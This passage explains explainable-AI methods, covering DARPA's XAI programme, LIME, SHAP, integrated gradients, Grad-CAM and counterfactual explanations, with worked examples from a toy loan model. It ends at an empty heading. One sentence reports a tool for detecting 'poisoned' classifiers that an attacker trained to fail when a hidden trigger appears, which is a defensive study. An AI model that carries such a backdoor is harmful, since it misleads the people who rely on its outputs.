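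An explanation would therefore have addressed some of the complaints. A defendant who could see the inputs and their weights could correct a wrong record, or object that a parent's time in jail should not affect the sentence. The same information might show which inputs produced the gap between black and white defendants. But a court would still have to decide which errors to equalise, and whether to use predictions in sentencing at all. Wisconsin's supreme court addressed part of the last question in 2016, when it allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if they received written warnings about the tool's limits.

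COMPAS is also a weak argument for research on explanation methods. Its owner chose to keep the formula secret, and publishing it would solve that problem. Explanation methods would matter only if the published formula proved too complicated to follow.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did a great deal to turn these concerns into an organised field. It planned its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning (2016) presented the plan to prospective contractors in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The programme was meant to help people who depend on a system's output, such as an analyst deciding which flagged videos are false alarms or an operator deciding which missions to give a drone. Gunning listed the questions such people would ask, including why the system did something, when it fails and how to correct its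 errors.

The research covered three areas: models that people could understand better, interfaces for presenting explanations, and the psychology of explanation. DARPA grouped the first two in its contracts because every developer team had to supply both a model and an interface. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes 11 such teams. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

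The plan assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning's chart of machine-learning methods showed deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable, with decision trees at the other end. Gunning and Aha call their version of the chart notional, so it illustrated the assumption and did not report measurements. The assumption had little support as a general statement about machine learning, and the pneumonia results were already a counterexample, since both additive models beat the random forest. It is more plausible for images and video, where a single pixel means nothing to a reader, and DARPA's teams did much of their work on such data.

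DARPA pursued three ways around the supposed trade-off. Some teams modified deep networks to learn features people could recognise, or to produce explanations alongside their outputs. Others tried to make readable models more accurate. The rest treated a finished model as a black box and inferred an approximate, readable version from its behaviour, as TREPAN had done in the 1990s.

The programme's most valuable decision was to require tests with people. Gunning and Aha argue that how effective an explanation is depends on how much it helps a user, which no automatic score can establish. The evaluation plan had users perform a task with full explanations, partial explanations and none, and also with a conventional system that could not explain itself. The evaluators would measure how satisfied users were, how well they predicted what the system would do, how well they performed the task, and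 whether they trusted the system when they should.

Matt Turek, a DARPA programme manager, summarised the results in a 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He reported that the user studies had about 12,700 participants, of whom 10,800 took part unsupervised on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for users to need help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make users do worse. Explanations helped more when the system was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.

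These findings give mixed support to routine explanation. If explanations help mainly with hard tasks and wrong outputs, then showing one every time means users spend effort on many that don't help them. But an organisation can't show explanations only for wrong outputs, because it doesn't know in advance which outputs are wrong. Turek's summary gives no effect sizes for these findings, so it doesn't show whether the benefit is worth the effort.

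Some of the clearest successes that Turek lists were technical. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in its training. Using these checks to correct its predictions raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. At Carnegie Mellon University, researchers built a tool that helps people find "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make mistakes when a hidden trigger appears. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated systems alone. In both cases the explanation helped to find or fix faults, and the user did not have to make a decision about a particular person.

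Results with decision-makers need more careful reading. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested explanations for a program that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays, using example images chosen to teach a radiologist why the program had reached its answer. Radiologists could predict the program's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. They had evidently learned something about the program, but this does not show that they diagnosed patients better. Turek also reports that letting users give a self-driving system advice raised their trust much more than explanations did, though higher trust is a benefit only if the system is trustworthy.

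DARPA's insistence on testing with users did not become standard practice. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory have found that papers on explainable AI often include no tests with people. In a talk summarised in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar, Simone Stumpf recalled that in 2016 the vision was for explanations to be useful to people with little knowledge of AI. Stumpf complained that researchers now have many technical scores for explanations, which they describe and measure in different ways.

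### The promises made for explanation

By 2021 advocates had promised at least four separate benefits, and by Lipton's standard each needs its own evidence:

- Developers would find faults before a model did harm, as the pneumonia researchers had. The test is whether they find faults that ordinary checks miss.
- People who use a model's advice would make better decisions. This was DARPA's main aim.
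- People affected by a decision would be able to contest it. COMPAS made this promise prominent, but DARPA's programme had little to offer here. Turek's chart of who needs explanations includes developers, end users and regulators, and leaves out the people whom the decisions are about.
- Organisations would be accountable to courts, regulators and the public for what their models do. For this purpose an outsider must be able to check the explanation, because an organisation that explains its own system can leave out whatever embarrasses it, as the developers of the Army's training game did.

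## How do feature attributions work?

A feature attribution divides the output for one case among that case's features. For the loan applicant with a risk of 55, most of the division looks obvious, because the lender's formula adds 10 points for low income, 10 for high debt and 5 for a missed payment. The formula adds another 20 points only when low income and high debt occur together, and someone must choose how to share them. Someone must also choose what to compare the applicant with, since even a person with no risk factors has a risk of 10. Attribution methods differ mostly in how they handle these two choices.

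### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near one case, whereas TREPAN had fitted a readable tree to a network's behaviour over all inputs. LIME is "model-agnostic", meaning that it works on any kind of model, because it needs only the original model's outputs.

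LIME first breaks the case into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It makes many altered copies with a random selection of parts removed (in photographs, it turns patches grey) and records the model's output for each copy. Copies that resemble the original count for more. For a case x, the weight of a copy z is

w(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²)

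where σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ w(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + complexity(g)

where f is the original model. The first term is the loss, which measures how far g's outputs are from f's, and the second keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues used a weighted sum of features for g and limited the number of features in it. The fitted weights are the explanation.

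The loan model has only eight possible kinds of applicant, so sampling is unnecessary. If all eight are weighted equally, the best-fitting sum is 5 + 20L + 20D + 5M, and the attributions are 20 for low income, 20 for high debt and 5 for the missed payment.

A more local fit uses only the applicant and the three neighbours who each differ in one factor. The applicant's risk would fall from 55 to 25 without the low income, to 25 without the high debt, and to 50 without the missed payment. The sum that fits these four cases is −10 + 30L + 30D + 5M, so the attributions are now 30, 30 and 5.

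Both answers are correct. Removing the low income would lower this applicant's risk by 30 points, and low income raises risk by 20 points on average across all kinds of applicant. Where LIME's answer falls between these two depends on the kernel width, σ, and the loan model provides no basis for choosing it. If the squared distance is the number of factors changed, a fit to all eight applicants attributes 29.6 points to low income when σ is 0.5, 24.6 when it is 1 and 21.2 when it is 2.

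Neither fit reproduces the lender's formula. The equal-weight fit gives this applicant a risk of 50 instead of 55, and the local fit gives a person with no risk factors a risk of −10. If limited to two features, LIME would also drop the missed payment.

The errors can be much larger on a realistic model. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, simulated data in which four features determined the answer and eight were noise, trained a model on it, and ran LIME on three cases. In the middle case, the model's output was 0.30 and LIME's simple model gave 0.47. In the case with the highest output, the simple model accounted for only 40% of the variation in the original model's outputs nearby, and the largest attribution went to a noise feature. Hall acknowledges that the original model might have learned some of the noise. Either way, anyone who reports a LIME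 explanation should always report how well the simple model fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) similarly argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in how LIME trains its simple model.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged another limit. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tone is in every patch. LIME could also be slow. On a laptop, it took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes to explain one by a large image network.

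### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, each raises the group's earnings by some amount. A member's share is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining.

For a model, the features are the members and the output is the earnings. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the share of feature i is

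φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is what i then adds.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the unknown features need substitute values. One choice is to set them to "no", as for an applicant with no risk factors. Another is to average over a population. The table uses a population in which half the people have each risk factor and the risk factors are independent of each other.

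| Known about the applicant | Risk if the rest are "no" | Average risk if the rest vary as in the population |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 27.5 |
| Low income | 20 | 37.5 |
| High debt | 20 | 37.5 |
| Missed payment | 15 | 30 |
| Low income, high debt | 50 | 52.5 |
| Low income, missed payment | 25 | 40 |
| High debt, missed payment | 25 | 40 |
| All three | 55 | 55 |

Against the applicant with no risk factors, the share of low income is

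⅓(20 − 10) + ⅙(50 − 20) + ⅙(25 − 15) + ⅓(55 − 25) = 20

Low income adds 10 points when it comes before high debt and 30 when it comes after. Each happens in half the orders, so low income gets the average, 20. High debt also gets 20. The missed payment adds 5 points in every order, so it gets 5. The shares sum to 45, the difference between 55 and 10.

Measured against the population, low income adds 10 points if it is considered before high debt and 15 if it is considered after, so its share is the average, 12.5. High debt also gets 12.5, and the missed payment gets 2.5. These shares sum to 27.5, the difference between the predicted risk of 55 and the average risk of 27.5.

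One set of numbers explains why this applicant is riskier than somebody with a clean record, and the other explains why the applicant is riskier than average. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the shares against a population are the average of the shares against each of its members. The applicant's low income explains nothing against the half of the loan population who also have low incomes, 20 points against the quarter with neither low income nor high debt, and 30 points against the quarter with high debt alone, so on average it explains 12.5 points.

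Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley's rule into common use under the name SHAP. They showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number per feature. They then listed three properties that such explanations should have:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output.
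- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever else is known, its attribution does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both. The equal-weight fit to the loan model, for example, violates local accuracy. It still gave the same 20, 20 and 5 as the Shapley values against a clean record, because the formula's only interaction is between two features. If the extra 20 points required all three risk factors, each feature would get 6⅔ of them under Shapley's rule but only 5 under the equal-weight fit.

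Popular measures of importance lack consistency. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare two small decision trees that predict the risk of a disease. The first gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else. The second adds 10 points for a cough, so a cough affects its predictions more. Yet "gain", a standard measure that credits each feature with the error its splits remove, rates the cough lower in the second tree than in the first.

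Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people recruited online to divide the first tree's 60-point rise above the average risk between the two symptoms. The most common choice was an equal split, which is also Shapley's answer. This is weak evidence for Shapley's rule, because fever and cough play identical roles in that model and most fair rules would split the credit equally.

The uniqueness proof shows how to divide the credit only after somebody has chosen what stands in for the unknown features. Both columns of the loan table lead to genuine Shapley values, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either one.

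### Computing SHAP values for large models

An exact calculation requires the model's output for every set of known features. Three features give 8 sets, and each additional feature doubles the number. Each pneumonia record has 46 features, which would give about 70 trillion sets per patient.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, avoids this by sampling sets and fitting a weighted sum, as LIME does. Where LIME's designers chose their weights by judgement, Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the fit produce Shapley values. A set of k features out of n gets the weight

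(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are known, which forces the sum to be exactly right in those two cases. In the loan model the other six sets each get a weight of ⅓, and the result is 10 + 20L + 20D + 5M. It gives exactly 55 for the applicant and 10 for a clean record. For somebody with only a low income it gives 30, although the lender's formula gives 20. Attributions that add up perfectly can still be a poor guide to what would happen to a different applicant.

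Lundberg and colleagues designed TreeSHAP for models made of decision trees, which are common in lending and other work with tabular data. When a tree tests an unknown feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way. A simple program would repeat this for every set of known features. TreeSHAP instead goes through each tree once and records what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each branch. It tracks the sizes separately because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on them.

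For T trees with at most K leaves and depth d, and n features, this reduces the number of steps from the order of T·K·2ⁿ to T·K·d², which no longer grows exponentially with the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues report that a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain. At that speed, explaining every output of a deployed model takes so little computing time that it is not a good reason to avoid doing so.

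The same paper describes SHAP interaction values, which report the effects of pairs of features separately from the effects of single features. Compared with a clean record, the loan applicant's values are 10 for low income, 10 for high debt, 5 for the missed payment and 20 for the combination of low income and high debt. These are the same numbers as in the lender's formula, whereas ordinary attributions combined them. The drawback is that explanations can become long, since 46 features form 1,035 pairs.

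### Gradient methods for images

A photograph can have hundreds of thousands of pixels, so methods that remove parts of the image and run the network again are slow. Gradient methods are faster because one backward pass through the network computes the gradient of an output with respect to every pixel. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel changes.

The simplest method is the saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes these maps for networks that label photographs. The method takes the gradient of a label's score with respect to each pixel, ignores the sign, and keeps the largest value among the pixel's colour channels. The brighter a pixel is on the map, the more a tiny change to it in the photograph would affect the score.

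Gradients can mislead because they describe only the effect of tiny changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though it produces the entire output. Something similar happens when a network already assigns nearly all the probability to one answer.

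Their remedy is called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the gradients on the way. The attribution to feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

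Integrated gradients can be applied to the loan formula if L, D and M can take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient for low income is 10 + 20D. For the applicant, D is 1, so the gradient is 30. A plain saliency map would therefore give 30, 30 and 5 for L, D and M, the same as the most local LIME fit. Along the line from a clean record to the applicant, D rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the gradient for low income averages 20, and integrated gradients gives 20, 20 and 5.

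Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking that the attributions add up to the correct total. For the loan, their formula with 20 steps gives attributions of 20.5, 20.5 and 5, which add up to 46 instead of 45.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose a model's output is the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the case being explained. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it alone limits the output along the straight line from the baseline to the case. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat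 subjective.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected more strongly to two rival methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output's credit back through the network layer by layer. Two networks can give identical outputs for every input and still get different attributions from these methods, which is a serious flaw for anyone who wants to understand the model's behaviour. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy their axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it supplies four new sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

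Grad-CAM takes a coarser view. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers contain grids called feature maps that show where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. Pixels mean little individually, but the maps in the last such layer often respond to parts of objects. Grad-CAM first finds how much each map Aₖ matters to the score y for a label, by averaging the gradient over the map's cells:

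αₖ = average over all cells of ∂y / ∂Aₖ

It then adds the maps together with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Suppose the label is "cat", and a map for pointed ears has a weight of 2 while a map for floppy ears has a weight of −1. If the maps' values in a cell are 3 and 1, the cell scores 5 and appears hot. If the values are 0 and 4, the cell scores −4, probably because there is a dog there, and Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero. For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, the heatmap had only 14 by 14 cells, so it can show that the network responded to the cat's head, but not whether it responded to the ears or the whiskers. To get finer detail, they multiplied the heatmap by a pixel-level gradient map.

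Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether a box drawn around the hottest region of a heatmap matched the labelled object. Counting wrong labels as failures, Grad-CAM failed on 56.5% of the photographs and a method based on plain saliency maps failed on 61.1%. The test measures how well a map locates objects, so it would penalise a map that correctly showed the network using the background. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cabbage butterfly, where the leaf was part of the evidence. Checking whether heatmaps are faithful to the network requires a different kind of test.

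### The choice of baseline

Every method so far compares the case with a reference that the user or the software has to choose. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and that the network scores near zero. They prefer a black image to random noise partly because it can give cleaner pictures, which is an argument from plausibility. But the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so every black pixel gets exactly zero when the baseline is black. If a network identified a beetle entirely by its black wing cases, the map would leave them blank.

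For tables of data, programmers often use zero as the baseline for every feature. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that this can be misleading because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. Suppose the programmer of the loan model had recorded adequate income as 1 and low income as 0. The all-zero applicant would then have a low income, so a low income would get no blame for the refusal, even though the model and the applicant were the same and only the labelling of the column had changed.

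A refused applicant presumably wants to be compared with people the lender approved. This still leaves a choice of which approved people to use, because the lender approves anyone with a risk of 30 or less, including people with quite different records.

| Compared with | Their risk | Low income | High debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An approved applicant with no risk factors | 10 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
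| An approved applicant with only a low income | 20 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| An approved applicant with only high debt | 20 | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| The average of the population | 27.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

A lender that did not want to mention income could choose the second row, and every number in it would be accurate. A fairer choice would be the average over everyone the lender approved, stated in advance and used for all applicants. The choice matters because lenders in the United States must notify refused applicants of the reasons. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) computes attributions for these notices by replacing the refused applicant's feature values with those of a "passing reference", an applicant who met the standard. The reasons on the notice can therefore depend on which passing applicant the lender picks.

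### Correlated features

Averaging over a population raises another problem when features are related. Suppose the lender's files also show whether an applicant lives in a poor district. The formula ignores this feature, but in the data the applicants from poor districts are exactly those with low incomes. There are two ways to average over an unknown feature.

The interventional way, also called marginal, draws values for the unknown features from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. It gives low income 12.5 points, high debt 12.5, the missed payment 2.5 and the district nothing. The conditional way draws only from people who match the applicant on the known features. Knowing the district also reveals income, so the district gets credit. The shares become about 5.8 for low income, 5.8 for the district, 13.3 for high debt and 2.5 for the missed payment. They still sum to 27.5,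 but about a fifth of the credit goes to the district, which the model never uses.

Interventional averaging builds cases that could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has held the same job for thirty years. The training data contained no such person, so the model's output may be arbitrary, but it is still included in the average. TREPAN had the same weakness when it generated artificial cases to query the model.

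Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but calculated it by assuming that features were independent, which in effect gave users the interventional version. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) objected that this assumption can produce very wrong explanations, even when the model is a simple weighted sum, and extended KernelSHAP to account for dependence.

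Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Income and district are linked in the world, but anyone can type in a new value for one without changing the other, and only the typed numbers cause the output. To find an input's effect on the program, one should therefore change that input and leave the rest alone. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds the practical objection that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data, because few people in a dataset match an applicant on many features.

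Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, since interventional values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the relationships in the data. The paper includes one experiment for each.

For the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the LendingClub website. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, replaced up to ten of them with the average in that order, and measured how quickly the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with interventional rankings. However, this result was close to guaranteed, because the interventional value of a feature in a weighted sum is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change the test measures. Applicants also can't set their own features to the average, so the test is weak evidence about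 recourse.

Chen and colleagues used gene measurements from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The trained model kept some genes and dropped others that were correlated with them. Conditional Shapley values gave some credit to the dropped genes and recovered more of the true 40. They also found that interventional values could reflect the correlations if the model was trained with a different method, which spreads weight among related genes. A scientist could therefore change the model instead of the explanation method.

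Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could help to expose bias by giving credit to a sensitive feature that the model uses only through a stand-in. In the lender's case, they would give credit to the district column. But if income and district always match, a formula that used district instead of income would get the same conditional values, so an auditor could not tell from them which feature the lender was using. Interventional values would show which one it was, and a simple check of correlations would reveal the link between the two. For questions about what a deployed model does, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument.

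*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, which considers causes outside the model, because a change in one feature can change another. If low income causes people to miss payments, income should get part of the credit assigned to missed payments, and the method separates this indirect effect from income's direct effect. This may be closer to what an applicant means by "why", but it requires knowing which features cause which, and the loan data alone would not establish that.

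### Advances in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made conditional values easier to estimate but has not ended the dispute. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) noted that their main disadvantage was the need to model how the features depend on each other. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this with models pretrained on many tables, which can make predictions for a new table without further training. The paper describes conditional values as the standard approach, which is debatable because Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the SHAP software's routine for trees had already moved to interventional averages.

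The terminology is not settled either. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for values that follow the causal structure of the data, and "random" for what Janzing and colleagues call interventional. Two auditors could both report interventional Shapley values for the same model but have calculated different quantities.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* examines when an attribution measures the evidence in the data as well as the behaviour of the model. Its proof requires that the model's probabilities are correct, that the averages are conditional, and that the averaging uses probabilities. Credit models often work instead in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. Suppose the unknown features leave an applicant equally likely to have log odds of 0 or 4. The average of the log odds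 is 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance of default. The average of the two probabilities is 74%, or log odds of about 1.05. Attributions that start from these two averages will differ, even if the rest of the calculation is the same.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They trace the differences between methods to five choices: how to represent a missing feature, which baseline to use, what path to follow from the baseline to the input, which altered copies of the input count as nearby, and how to pass credit back through a network's layers. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind published attributions. Developers and auditors could use the completed checklist to repeat a calculation. Someone refused a loan would get little from most of it, but could use one plain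 sentence saying whom the lender compared them with.

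## How do counterfactual explanations work, and do they help the people affected?

A counterfactual explanation compares a refused applicant with a slightly altered version of themselves, whereas a feature attribution compares them with somebody else. An example is "if your debt had been low, the lender would have approved the loan." This answers "why not approved?", one of the questions that Miller thought a refused applicant might have in mind.

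*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people such explanations after every automated decision, favourable or not. The explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a different result. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered it at £45,000. The applicant doesn't need to know how the model works, and the lender doesn't have to reveal it.

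### Finding the nearest change

Training adjusts a model's weights, whereas Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input. For a case x and a desired output y′, they look for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ · [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model. The first term measures how far the new output is from the desired one, and d measures how far the altered case is from the original. A larger λ gives more importance to reaching the desired output. The program repeatedly raises λ and solves the problem again until the output is close enough to y′.

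For the loan applicant, let y′ be 30, the highest risk the lender accepts, and let each changed factor count as a distance of 1.

| Change | New risk | Score when λ = 0.001 | Score when λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 0.625 | 6.25 |
| Remove the missed payment | 50 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Remove the high debt | 25 | 1.025 | 1.25 |
| Remove the low income | 25 | 1.025 | 1.25 |
| Remove both high debt and low income | 15 | 2.225 | 4.25 |

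When λ is 0.001, changing nothing gives the lowest score and leaves the applicant without a loan. When λ is 0.01, removing either the high debt or the low income gives the same lowest score and is enough for approval. Removing only the missed payment never gives the lowest score.

Each of the two successful changes lowers the risk by 30 points, yet low income and high debt each had a Shapley value of only 20 against an applicant with no risk factors. The figures differ because the formula adds 20 points when the two factors occur together. Removing either factor eliminates all 20 of these points, along with the 10 that the factor adds by itself, whereas Shapley values split the shared points equally between the two. The effects of removal count the shared 20 points twice, so they add up to 65 instead of 45.

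This difference could mislead an applicant. Subtracting 20 from 55 gives 35, which is still above the lender's limit, so an applicant who treated the attributions as advice would wrongly conclude that paying off the debt would not secure the loan.

A single counterfactual may give an applicant enough to act on, but it is a poor basis for contesting a decision because it leaves out other factors the model used. An applicant who hears only about the debt doesn't learn that income also mattered, or that the model uses missed payments at all. If the lender had recorded the applicant's income wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

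### Measuring distance

The answer also depends on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race. They asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distances, the program mostly changed the grade averages, because they span a much smaller range than exam scores. It proposed a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another.

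To fix this, they divided each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance between people's values and the median. They also summed the sizes of the changes without squaring them, which tends to leave most features unchanged. The program then produced simple statements, such as that one student would have had an average prediction if their LSAT score had been 34.

For both black students in the examples, however, the nearest counterfactual included being white. This is useless as advice, but it gives the students strong grounds for a complaint because it shows that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Similarly, a counterfactual about debt doesn't show that the lender ignores missed payments.

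### Offering several counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several different counterfactuals, because the nearest one may not be the most useful. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, turned this into a program called DiCE. It searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once and minimises

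average loss + λ₁ · average distance from the original − λ₂ · diversity

The loss is zero once an output is safely past the approval threshold. Wachter and colleagues' squared term penalises overshooting the target, for example when the applicant's risk falls to 25 and the target is 30.

DiCE calculates diversity as the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1 / (1 + distance) for each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², so two identical counterfactuals have a diversity of 0. In the loan example, "low debt" and "adequate income" differ in two factors, so d = 2 and their diversity is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. This higher score favors reporting both.

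Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets, including COMPAS records and loans from LendingClub. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when it had to produce ten at a time. On the COMPAS data, none of the simpler methods in the comparison could produce more than six. But because DiCE's counterfactuals were more varied, they were also further from the original case.

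Unlike a LIME explanation, a counterfactual shows what the model itself does with an altered input, so it can't misstate the model's output for that input. It is less clear whether a few counterfactuals help people understand the model. Mothilal and colleagues tested this using a simple program in place of a person. The program labelled each new case according to the nearest example it had seen. With at most ten counterfactuals, it imitated the model about as well as LIME did with 5,000 samples. They acknowledge that this cannot replace experiments with people.

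Gradient-based searches like these have trouble with models made of decision trees, because a tree's output changes in jumps. In *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, Lučić (2022) replaces the trees with a smooth approximation during the search. The method found a counterfactual for every case in the datasets, and its counterfactuals were closer to the original cases than those from existing methods.

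### Changes that people cannot make

Some of DiCE's counterfactuals make strange advice. One defendant would have received bail if they had been white, or if the charge had been less serious. For one unmarried woman in a census dataset, several counterfactuals that raised her predicted income included getting married, presumably because married people in the data earned more. Users can keep features that can't change constant and set limits on others, such as a maximum income.

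People also differ in which changes they can make. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, distinguish changes a person cannot make from those the person would find difficult. In simulations with loan data, they gave applicants random difficulty scores. When their program imposed steep penalties on difficult changes, a measure of how often it recommended the hardest ones fell from 0.83 to 0.19. Nearly all the recommendations would still have reversed the refusal, but the resulting applicants looked less realistic, with the plausibility score falling from 0.84 to 0.50.

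Absolute limits caused more trouble, and in many cases left no good recommendation. No algorithm can change this, because the limits come from people's circumstances. An applicant who can neither earn more nor pay off debt has no recourse under the invented lender's formula, and the lender should admit this instead of recommending something impossible. Budde and colleagues also found that ignoring personal limits can hide unfairness. Women in their data already received more demanding recommendations than men, and the gap widened when the simulated applicants had personal limits, even ones assigned at random.

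### Changes with side effects

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that people can learn from a counterfactual what their circumstances would need to be, but not what to do to bring them about. Suppose a lender approves a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

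But suppose people save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 would then add $3,000 to the balance, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is exactly $225,000. The raise in the counterfactual was two and a half times as large as necessary, because the calculation held the bank balance fixed.

Advice can also fail because following it has side effects. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who act on a counterfactual explanation by moving their rice paddy to a higher altitude. The move would also lower the temperature by about 1°C for every 100 metres, which could cancel out the benefit.

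They therefore propose searching for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest altered case. For each possible action, the program works out all the consequences before it checks the model's output. This is clearly the right question for recourse, but answering it requires a causal model of how each feature affects the others, such as how salary affects savings. Wachter and colleagues deliberately did without one, because such models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also argued that a person checking records for errors doesn't need one, since a clerk can mistype the salary and leave the savings balance correct.

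### Advice that expires

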